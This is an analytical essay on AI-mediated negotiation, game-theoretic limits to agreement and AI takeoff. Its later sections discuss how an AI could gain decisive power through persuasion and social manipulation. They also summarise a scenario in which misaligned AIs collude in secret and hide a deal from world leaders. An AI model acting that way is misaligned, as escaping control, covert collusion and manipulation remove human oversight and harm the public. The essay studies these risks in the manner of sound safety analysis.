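The extra steps helped most when the parties competed. When the parties preferred to settle the easy issues first, both mediators did worse than no mediator, perhaps because they interrupted progress the parties were already making. The steps also contained advice from mediation theory and led the model to intervene more often, so deliberation may not explain the gains.

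GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of each intervention, and its ratings were almost uncorrelated with whether agreement then rose (0.01). Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties reject even good suggestions, and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open. In the second case, the mediator would score poorly on a measure based on rising agreement despite doing its job.

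Simulation lets researchers test a mediator on the same dispute many times. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models for both the disputants and the mediator, with legal experts evaluating the results. But simulated users in other research have been more cooperative than people, and a simulated disputant loses nothing by accepting a compromise that a real one would resent.

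## Obstacles to agreement that better reasoning does not remove

People sometimes have good reason to turn down a mediator's proposal. Two parties can reason well and want a deal but still fail to reach one because each hides information from the other, neither can be sure the other will keep its word, or they want incompatible things.

War is the most destructive kind of failed negotiation. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why two rational states would ever fight, since both would be better off agreeing to the likely result in advance and avoiding the losses of fighting. Suppose they are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

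An explanation of war between rational states has to show what keeps them from agreeing on a split that both prefer to war. Fearon finds two convincing answers, private information and commitment problems. He accepts a third in principle, a dispute over something the two sides can't divide, but doubts that it explains many wars.

### Private information

If each state is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. They might disagree about who would win because war is complicated and their analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon calls this bounded rationality, and better reasoning should reduce it. But they might also disagree because each has secrets about its own army or its willingness to fight, which the other can't learn by thinking harder about the facts it already has.

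Two states in a dispute could both gain by sharing what they know, but each also gains by exaggerating its strength. Fearon models a state that can announce what it would fight for before its rival makes a demand. If the state loses nothing by making the announcement, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears. If the demand did depend on the announcement, every state would announce whatever led to the smallest demand, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

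In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better information about both armies but no good way to share it, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

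A state can make its warnings more believable by taking costly actions, such as mobilizing troops. But the actions that best show a willingness to fight also tend to make war more likely.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information limits what any bargaining procedure can achieve, even in a simple sale. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer wants. Each knows their own value for the object, but only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

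Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the buyer values it less.
- Each party does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does too.
- Each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out.
- Nobody else puts in money.

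The theorem applies to ordinary haggling even though it requires honesty. For any bargaining game in which the parties bluff, a mediator could ask each party for its true value in confidence and then bluff on its behalf exactly as that party would have. The outcome would be the same, and neither party would gain by lying to the mediator. This result, which economists call the revelation principle, extends the theorem to every possible set of rules, including any that a very intelligent mediator might invent.

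Suppose Ruth is selling an oven that Omar wants, and the oven's value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Omar values the oven more than Ruth does half the time, and in those cases the gap averages about $333. If they traded in exactly those cases, their expected combined gain would be about $167.

If Ruth sells Omar the oven only when he values it at least *t* more than she does, the expected gain is 1/6 − *t*²/2 + *t*³/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best procedure that is voluntary, needs no subsidy and gives nobody a reason to lie sets *t* at 1/4. The expected gain is then 9/64, or about $141, which is 84% of the maximum.

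A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Ruth and Omar each write down a price, and they trade at the average if his price is at least as high as hers. In equilibrium, Ruth asks for two-thirds of her value plus $250, and Omar offers two-thirds of his plus $83. If the oven is worth $400 to her and $600 to him, she asks for $517, he offers $483, and they miss a trade worth $200. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but these are the least valuable ones.

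| Procedure | Smallest gap at which they trade | Expected total gain | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy | Any | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary procedure without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Broker maximizing its own profit | 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The last row applies when Ruth and Omar can trade only through a broker. The broker profits most by blocking many good trades, and it keeps half of the gain from the rest. A mediator's own interests can therefore reduce the parties' gains more than the secrets they keep from each other.

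A mediator that reasons better can't beat 84% under these conditions, but one with money to subsidize trades could. Whenever Omar reports a higher value than Ruth, it could charge him the value she reports and pay her the value he reports. Neither could get a better price by lying. The mediator would have to cover the difference, which averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from the trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough. A mediator that could verify the two values would need neither honest reports nor a subsidy, because it could set a price between them.

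The 84% figure applies only to this example, and some changes to the conditions remove the problem. If Ruth's value can only be 1 or 4 and Omar's only 0 or 3, with each equally likely, a fixed price of 2 captures every worthwhile trade. According to work cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the inefficiency also shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. It is harder to avoid when two parties have nobody else to deal with. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) raises the same concern about deals that combine several assets or terms, such as patent portfolios and labor contracts.

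### Commitment problems

Even parties who know everything about each other can fail to agree if one of them will later have a reason to break the deal. Suppose a deal gives Ruth the van and Omar the client list. Ruth could then join the rival firm and phone the same clients, so Omar would be foolish to sign unless a court would enforce her promise not to.

States usually have no such court. Suppose two of them are dividing $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the money not yet divided. One state has an 80% chance of winning this year, but its rival is growing stronger, and next year the chance will be only 10%. If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is $100. Next year its rival can take everything, because the declining state would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. Fighting now is worth $140 on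 average, so the declining state attacks.

Both states would do better than in war if the rising state gave up all of this year's money and $60 of next year's. The declining state would have $160 and the rising state $40, compared with $140 and $20 from war. The rising state would promise this, but nothing would make it pay next year. Neither side has hidden or miscalculated anything, so better reasoning wouldn't help. Fearon suggests that the rising state could instead give away part of whatever is making it stronger.

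Fearon compares some military standoffs to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again can sustain cooperation in a public goods game, but it doesn't protect the gunslingers, because one who has been killed can't retaliate.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) measured how much enforcement helps AI agents. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of colored squares, and each often needed the other to pay for some of its moves. Without a contract, promises to pay weren't binding, and the agents failed to keep 32% of them on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small version of Qwen3.

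When software enforced a contract that the agents had negotiated, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the rules. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with these contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with contracts written in ordinary language and interpreted by an AI judge. Agents with ordinary-language contracts often refused further trades that they still needed, saying the contract was enough.

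On boards where only one agent needed help, software-enforced contracts raised the weaker agent's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's, so a binding contract may not attract a party that can already manage alone. Most of the six models played each board only once under each type of contract, and all six are now old.

### Opposed interests

Two parties who know everything relevant and can enforce any contract may still disagree about the split. In Fearon's $100 example, both states can work out by careful reasoning that a peaceful deal should give each of them more than $30, but this doesn't determine who should get the other $40. A stronger reasoner on each side could produce better arguments for opposite answers. Sometimes no deal would benefit both parties, as when Ruth values the oven more than Omar does and so should keep it.

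Inventive reasoning can help when a dispute seems to have only two outcomes. Payments, lotteries and links to other issues can make most disputes divisible, provided the people involved will accept them. The quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns as king, but Fearon notes that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable.

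Larger groups face another conflict of interest, since each member may want an agreement but prefer to leave the contributions to others. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that when participation is voluntary, people can stay out of the bargaining and still benefit from what others provide. Outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient outcome. In an experiment by Hong and Lim (2016), groups did not reach full efficiency, but they came closer than the theory predicted, especially the larger groups.

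### Pledges that bind only together

Suppose ten towns share a polluted river. Each can pay 6 to clean its own stretch, and each clean stretch is worth 1 to every town, including the one that paid. If all ten pay, each ends up with 10 − 6 = 4. If only one pays, it ends up with 1 − 6 = −5. Whatever the others do, a town is better off by 5 if it doesn't pay. A mediator that can hold parties to their commitments can change these incentives.

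Suppose a mediator collects pledges that bind only if all ten towns sign. If any other town refuses, a town that signed pays nothing. If the other nine sign, signing gets a town 4 instead of 0. A town can therefore pledge without trusting the others or predicting what they will do. But the mediator needs some way to collect the money once all ten have signed. If it could only give advice, each town would still gain 5 by breaking its promise.

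Crowdfunding works on a similar principle. The standard version returns everyone's money if the total misses a threshold (Tabarrok, 2017, *Making Markets Work Better*). In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed that if the campaign fails, the organizer also pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. With a bonus of 1, a town would gain by signing even if the others refused.

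Requiring all ten signatures gives every town a veto. A town might refuse because it has miscalculated, resents a neighbor or wants an extra payment for signing. If each town independently had a 5% chance of refusing, all ten would sign only 60% of the time. At least eight would sign 99% of the time, so a lower threshold seems safer, but it also rewards towns for staying out.

| Signatures required | Each signer gets, if only that many sign | Each holdout gets | Refusals that block the deal |
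| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | No holdouts | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

With a threshold of eight, each of eight signers gets 2 and each of the two holdouts gets 8. Every town would rather be a holdout, but if three hold out, nobody gets anything. A higher threshold allows fewer free riders but makes each refusal more likely to make the agreement fail. Better reasoning can help the towns choose a threshold, but a holdout will still prefer 8 to 2.

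Many treaties already use participation thresholds, which are particularly common in environmental treaties, where countries have strong reasons to free-ride (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009, *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*). In the laboratory experiments reported in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, thresholds worked very well when the efficient agreement needed everyone. When it needed only some of the players, people often deliberately blocked profitable agreements. They may have objected to others free-riding, much as Omar might reject a small gain because Ruth's is so much larger.

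Most national pledges under the Paris Agreement are unconditional, so a country that does more has little assurance that others will follow. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes making each country's commitment depend on what the others commit to.

### What AI might change

AI could ease several of these obstacles without reasoning better than people do. It could check accounts and measurements that neither side trusts the other to report. It could draft conditional agreements for many parties at little cost, then monitor whether the parties comply. A party could also make some promises more believable by handing a decision to an AI delegate that it can't later overrule. Wyse and colleagues mention economists' speculation about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents lower the cost of detailed agreements enough for people to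 reach far more of them. Even modest savings could matter, because Dixit and Olson's efficient outcome is so sensitive to bargaining costs.

Other obstacles would remain. No document shows how much an oven is worth to Omar. Making agreements easier to draft doesn't settle who gets the larger share or stop a town from refusing to join. If a monitor detects a broken promise, someone still has to enforce the promise.

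A more ambitious argument is that AI could change the conditions that make agreement impossible, for example through better prediction. If an AI could tell from reliable records that the oven is worth less than $400 to Ruth and more than $600 to Omar, the two ranges would no longer overlap, and a fixed price of $500 would work every time. A less precise prediction would also help. If both values were equally likely to be anywhere between $450 and $550, the best procedure would still capture only 84% of the possible gain, but the average loss would fall from $26 to $2.60. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* suggests that highly capable AI might also make pledge contracts more useful by predicting how much people value a project.

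AI delegates could also forget what they learn. An inventor who explains an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, but the investor won't pay without seeing it. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose letting the two sides' AI agents meet inside secure hardware that deletes everything if they don't reach a deal. In their model, the inventor can then reveal the idea safely. If it is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it, the two sides split the extra $600,000 evenly.

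This removes the risk of theft and lets the investor's agent verify the invention. However, the model assumes that the investor has no private information about its own valuation, so it doesn't overcome the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem. The hardware is also safe only for secrets up to a certain value. Above that, the companies running it could gain more by colluding to steal the secrets than they would risk in penalties. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) argues that credible forgetting could make several other kinds of bargaining more efficient, but notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware.

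Agents have to recognize when it is safe to disclose information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models represent an inventor and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the setting as insecure and 0.45 when it described it as secure. Adding a successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, and three models disclosed less than they had without the check. A failed check lowered the average to 0.09. The models reacted sensibly to a warning, but many gave an unsupported claim of safety almost as much weight as apparent proof. The checks were simulated, so the experiment tested the models' reactions, not the hardware.

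Delegates might also be honest by disposition, or let others inspect how they make decisions. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies to parties that would lie when it benefits them, so two reliably honest delegates could exceed it. But Ruth could give her honest delegate a false value for the oven, so the lie would enter before the delegates negotiate. Letting agents read each other's code does not reliably prevent deception either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models with this access sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

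AI could also make agreement harder. A state that expects its rival to gain a large advantage from AI is in the same position as the declining state in the two-year example. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. The rival might promise not to exploit its lead, but the other state would have to decide whether to attack before it could find out whether the rival would keep that promise.

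## What the evidence means for takeoff and decisive advantage

A state deciding whether to attack a rival for leading in AI has to judge what the rival could do with that lead. Weapons and hacking are the usual worries. Some writers add that an AI far better than people at persuasion could gain power largely by talking.

According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and get people to act as it wanted.

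Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more recent version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of millions of copies of an AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Some copies would work on software, hacking and physical technology, and others on relationship building and statecraft. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world, by force or influence, if it chose to. He also worries that a government could use the AI as a "virtual Bismarck" to plan its diplomacy and strategy.

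Both writers treat social skill as one route to power among several. For that route to lead to a decisive strategic advantage, four claims have to be true:

1. As AI gets better at reasoning, it also gets better at dealing with people.
2. Skill with people can bring money, allies and control.
3. Rivals with their own AI can't match or cancel the advantage.
4. All of this happens before others can respond.

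If the four claims were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 24%. But they aren't independent, because an AI that rapidly improved its own successors would make both the third and the fourth more likely. An AI could also gain a decisive advantage without much social skill, since Bostrom's list has five other items.

### From reasoning to skill with people

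The experiments give mixed support to the claim that better reasoning improves social skill. Reasoning helps a model calculate what a deal is worth. But the model's other training heavily influences how much of the surplus it takes, whether it cooperates and how well it persuades.

Bostrom's argument can hold even if reasoning ability transfers only weakly to social skills. As Grace notes in her summary, an AI with strong research skills might build the social skills it lacks. Researchers have already done something similar on a small scale by training a 30-billion-parameter model to haggle better than GPT-5.4. An AI that is good at research could presumably do the same, so the lack of transfer from mathematics may not matter for long.

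Social skill might even come first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The contest in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters fits that prediction, at least for short text conversations.

Direct training works best where attempts are quick and safe and success is easy to measure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by comparing the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from experience, but this took over two decades because developers had to limit the added risk at each stage.

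Haggling over a cologne is more like AlphaZero's problem, because a model can practice thousands of times and see its profit after each attempt. Holding an alliance together during a war is more like driving, but with far fewer chances to practice. An AI could practice on simulated politicians, but simulated users have so far been too cooperative to replace real people.

Bostrom also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that raises three times as much for charity as a professional canvasser is impressive, but it is far from outperforming all the world's diplomats, advertisers and other AIs together.

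Even a very large gain in intelligence might not bring a similar gain in power. Grace quotes this objection from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent AI and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

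### From skill with people to power

The claim that persuasion brings power is strongest where few people make the decisions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an adult talking a child into something against the child's interests, and warns that such persuasion would matter most where power is heavily concentrated. An AI might gain more power by persuading leaders to approve more data centers or loosen regulation.

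Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of persuading any official it talks to, and each official decides independently. It has a 60% chance of getting its way if one ruler decides alone, but only an 8% chance if five officials must all agree. If a majority of the five is enough, its chance rises to 68%, so having a committee decide does not by itself offer protection. The officials might do better if they compared what the AI had told them, and the AI might do better if it could choose which officials to approach.

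Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become so persuasive. They distinguish capability from power and argue that people can prevent a capable AI from gaining power. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In many tests of AI persuasion, the listener gives up nothing, or at most a small bonus that goes to charity, and people often give to charity willingly.

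The newer donation experiment is some evidence against this prediction but doesn't refute it, since participants were giving away at most £1. Another result from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's greater speed is irrelevant to most tasks. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and message length. Narayanan and Kapoor did acknowledge that they hadn't settled how much to allow for people's limited patience.

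Amodei expects much stronger effects from AI that learns about a person over years. He thinks a more powerful model could effectively brainwash many people into any ideology. In the closest experiment, a chatbot's covert persuasion barely moved opinion, mainly because the subject seldom came up. That suggests a company would struggle to change its customers' politics without their noticing. The result is weaker evidence about a dictatorship, which could have its chatbot raise a subject every day and punish people for using a different one.

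Bargaining skill could earn money more directly. In Project Deal, the stronger model's advantage on each item was worth about a fifth of the median price. A large company that saved that much on all its purchases would gain a lot, but its suppliers would then have good reason to get better agents.

Money and persuasion can also help an AI acquire other abilities. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a highly manipulative AI could recruit human AI researchers, and that an AI with ordinary social skills could do so with enough money. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether persuasion could give a country a decisive advantage without force or economic dominance.

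### Rivals with AI of their own

When two opposing campaigns over a bypass use equally persuasive AI, much of each side's advantage cancels out. One side can dominate only if its AI stays more persuasive than its rivals'.

Amodei thinks this could happen. He argues that any defenses people develop, such as ways to resist propaganda, will need comparably powerful AI. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a leader might extend its lead until others could no longer catch up. On this account, though, social skill adds little to the leader's advantage, because an actor with a runaway lead in AI would probably also be ahead in weapons and hacking.

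Amodei's reply is more convincing for drones than for persuasion. People can protect themselves from a persuasive AI without having one of their own. They can refuse to talk to it, take a week to decide, ask someone they trust or walk away from a negotiation. But they lose more by using these defenses if the leader controls something they need, such as a new medicine.

Rivals can also attack the leader's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI superpowers are already in this situation because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

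Rivals can respond with sabotage only if they realize what is happening. Amodei makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, warning that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment to retaliate. If a state gained allies through superhuman diplomacy, each new treaty could look like ordinary politics.

Laws could also affect whether rivals have access to the same abilities. In *Import AI 462* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that if the market decides who gets persuasive AI, advertising and marketing could become far more effective. If only governments can use it, he writes, they gain power over everyone else, which would be especially dangerous under an authoritarian regime.

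A balance of power between states wouldn't protect people from their own governments. Amodei points out that several powers could each use strong AI to repress their own populations without being able to defeat one another. Most people could therefore be powerless even if no country had a decisive advantage over the world.

### How fast people can respond

Amodei's imagined AI works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but it would spend much of a negotiation waiting. Suppose one side needs a day for analysis, and the other then needs nine days to consult its lawyers and board. An AI that does the analysis 100 times faster would shorten the negotiation only from ten days to 9.01.

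Running many copies helps more, because a million copies could conduct a million such negotiations in the same nine days. This would be a large advantage in fundraising or electioneering, where each conversation can succeed separately. It would help less with an alliance in which each country waits to see whether the previous one joins. If ten countries each take nine days to decide, the alliance takes 90 days to form, however many copies are available.

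Those delays might give rivals time to react, but three months could be too short for several governments to consult and agree on a response. However, the effects of persuasion tend to fade within months, so an AI that relied on it would have to use its support quickly or keep renewing it.

### Two ideas of a fast takeoff

The speed of takeoff depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow, but decisive advantage also depends on how quickly someone can put those abilities to use. Much of the disagreement about speed comes from people emphasizing different parts of this process.

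Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products happen on different timescales. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories benefited only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and reorganized the work.

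Some of the delay comes from the need for agreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that using a new technology well often requires organizations to solve coordination problems or reform slow institutions. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of not modernizing are clear.

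If better reasoning doesn't bring social skill, the need to get people to agree will still slow takeoff. An AI might design an excellent air traffic system in an afternoon, but airlines, controllers and legislators would still have to agree on who pays for it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize forecasters for treating artificial general intelligence as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. Weak transfer from reasoning to social skill makes that outcome less plausible, because an AI that can't get people to agree would have trouble getting them to reform their institutions.

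The opposing argument is that a company can do AI research without much agreement from outsiders. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a company that automates most of its research and progresses ten times faster, so that a year's progress takes about five weeks. The company could run many of the experiments on chips it already had, without persuading anyone outside.

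Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. He thought AI might be able to build its successors on its own within one or two years. Narayanan and Kapoor had written months earlier that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They believe obstacles outside the technology would limit AI's effects even if this happened, though they acknowledge that they would then be more likely to be wrong.

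AI research isn't completely free of bargaining either. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and a company that needs more chips also needs suppliers, investors and electricity. How much human agreement slows AI down therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Who has to agree | How much could an AI's social skill help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve training methods on existing chips | The company's managers | Very little |
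| Build a larger data center | Investors, suppliers, grid operators and local officials | Some |
| Modernize air traffic control | Legislators, airlines and controllers | A lot, if the main obstacle is finding acceptable terms |
| Limit an arms race | Rival governments | Some, but enforcement would remain a problem |

AI's abilities could therefore grow quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. Weak transfer from reasoning to negotiation and coordination would do little to prevent this rapid growth, as long as better methods mattered more than extra chips. It would do more to slow the spread of AI through hospitals, courts and public services.

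Military use might spread faster, because a government can order its army to adopt a system. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument for slow change does not cover one of the most likely sources of a decisive advantage.

### When technical progress outruns agreement

If transfer is weak, an AI could reason well but have poor social skills. It would be less likely to gain power by persuading people, but also less able to help them agree on how to handle the technology it creates.

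Suppose AI research produces one dangerous new capability a year, and governments take three years to agree on rules for each. At any time, about three capabilities have no rules. If research becomes three times faster and diplomacy doesn't, the number rises to nine. Reaching each agreement in one year would bring it back to three.

Amodei raises a similar concern when he writes that humanity is about to receive enormous power and may not have the political and social maturity to use it. This could be dangerous even if no one gains a decisive advantage. Several countries with roughly equal AI could all deploy systems they considered unsafe because none could rely on the others to wait.

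Narayanan and Kapoor reply that societies have dealt with such races before. Companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in the early steamboat, meatpacking and aviation industries, until regulators made them bear the costs. Safety also seems to have helped in the self-driving car industry, where Cruise fell behind the more cautious Waymo partly because Cruise lost its license.

These examples all involve companies subject to a government. States usually have no equivalent authority to make them comply, so the examples are less reassuring about a race between countries. Better negotiation alone might not solve that problem because, as Fearon argued about war, two states may know which deal they would prefer and still have no way to hold each other to it.

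In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organization Forethought recommends developing AI tools for coordination sooner. For example, automated negotiation could help AI companies and countries find and commit to alternatives to racing. Forethought argues that developers have some control over which applications arrive first, so they can speed up these tools instead of waiting for general progress to produce them.

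Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives two reasons to think AI could make agreement easier. AI can process the large amounts of information involved in negotiations among many parties. A sufficiently secure AI could also act as a trusted intermediary, letting parties use sensitive information they won't currently share.

The proposal might backfire if work on negotiation tools also sped up AI in general. Forethought argues in its appendices to *AI Tools for Existential Security* that such tools seem peripheral to the main work of advancing AI. The training experiments give that view some support, since teaching a small model to haggle didn't require a stronger general model.

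However, those experiments taught the model to pay less, partly by bluffing. A tool built to help one side win could make both sides more suspicious, so developers would need to reward models for finding and keeping agreements, not just for getting a larger share. In Forethought's example, finding terms is also easier than verifying compliance. A tool that helped countries identify a good alternative to racing would achieve little if they couldn't check that everyone had stopped.

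### Deals between AIs

AIs might also gain an advantage by coordinating with each other better than people do, so a group of them might dominate even if no single AI could.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents a scenario in which this happens. Agent-4, an American AI whose goals conflict with its developers', lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy secretly allies with Deep-1, China's leading AI. Each would prefer to cooperate only until it could seize power alone, so they make themselves depend on each other by mixing copies of both systems throughout the Chinese company's operations.

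Later, these two AIs threaten a war, then negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to people. The two agree to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Since none of the three can rely on the others to keep the deal, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. World leaders accept Consensus-1 as the enforcer of an arms control treaty, and most don't know about the deal between the AIs.

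The scenario suggests two ways AIs might solve commitment problems that people can't. They could combine into one interdependent system, or build a successor that each of them could inspect and trust. People can create governments and courts, but they can't design a judge's goals.

This story is fiction meant to explore possibilities, and Kokotajlo thinks its events are a bit too fast and too optimistic. The main author first tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations. Both ran into problems, but the author isn't sure whether that reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. Even in the story, the AIs need people's help. Manufacturing enough chips to run Consensus-1 takes nearly a year, and governments must first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

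Current models are often unreliable partners. Agents often broke promises that no contract enforced, and copies of o3 withheld information from each other even when told to cooperate. Software-enforced contracts improved results substantially, which suggests that AIs' advantage may depend more on building good enforcement than on their natural ability to cooperate.

If AIs learn to coordinate well, a balance of power between countries would offer less protection than it seems to. Even if each country had an AI as strong as its rivals', the AIs might make a deal with each other at everyone else's expense. But the same ability could help people if the AIs stayed loyal to them. A group of smaller countries whose AIs could quickly draft and enforce agreements might be able to stand up to a much stronger rival.

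### Evidence that would change the assessment

The four claims behind the social route to decisive advantage are specific enough to test, at least in part:

| Claim | What would raise confidence | What would lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better reasoning brings skill with people | Training a model only on mathematics makes it better at bargaining with people whose priorities it has to discover | New models keep getting better at mathematics but improve with people only when developers train them for it |
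| Skill with people brings power | AI persuades people to accept large personal costs, and they don't change their minds months later | Its influence disappears when people have a lot to lose or time to consult others |
| Rivals can't match it | The strongest model keeps a large lead over people who use the second-strongest | Cheap models trained to bargain hold their own against the strongest general models |
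| It happens too fast for others to respond | AI helps one side form alliances in days that would normally take months | Negotiations take about as long as before because people still have to approve the terms |

The small model trained to haggle outperformed GPT-5.4 as a buyer, which counts against the claim that rivals need the strongest general model to compete. But it haggled only over prices, and building an alliance might require abilities that are much harder to train.

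The most useful test of coordination among AIs would pair models from different companies and give each a chance to gain by breaking an agreement. If the models kept their agreements without outside enforcement, and more reliably than people in the same situation, an alliance between AIs would seem more likely. For takeoff, the important measurement is how much faster AI research becomes when the supply of chips stays fixed. A large speedup would show that AI could advance quickly even while negotiations over new data centers dragged on.

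## What an AI mediator would need in order to be trusted

An AI mediator between rival AI companies, or between countries in an arms race, would hear secrets that each side keeps from the other. The parties would need it to be impartial and discreet as well as clever. They could easily misjudge these qualities, and either trust a mediator they shouldn't or reject a trustworthy one.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found signs of misplaced trust in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They put 879 people in groups of three and had them hold five-minute discussions about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations depending on the results. In the larger of their two studies, each group had one round without a facilitator and two facilitated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions each time.

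The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred the rounds that had them. The main reason people gave was that the AI included everyone, although participation was no more equal in the transcripts. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported trusting the process more in the conditions where this happened. A satisfaction survey alone would not have detected these shifts, though the analysis of them was exploratory and the largest may partly reflect chance.

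### Acceptance and disclosure

Knowing that an AI is involved usually lowers trust. Economists led by Fabian Dvorak found this in economic games with more than 3,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026). *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations that disclosed using AI were trusted less, mainly because they seemed less legitimate. The drop in trust was smaller among people who already had a good opinion of AI.

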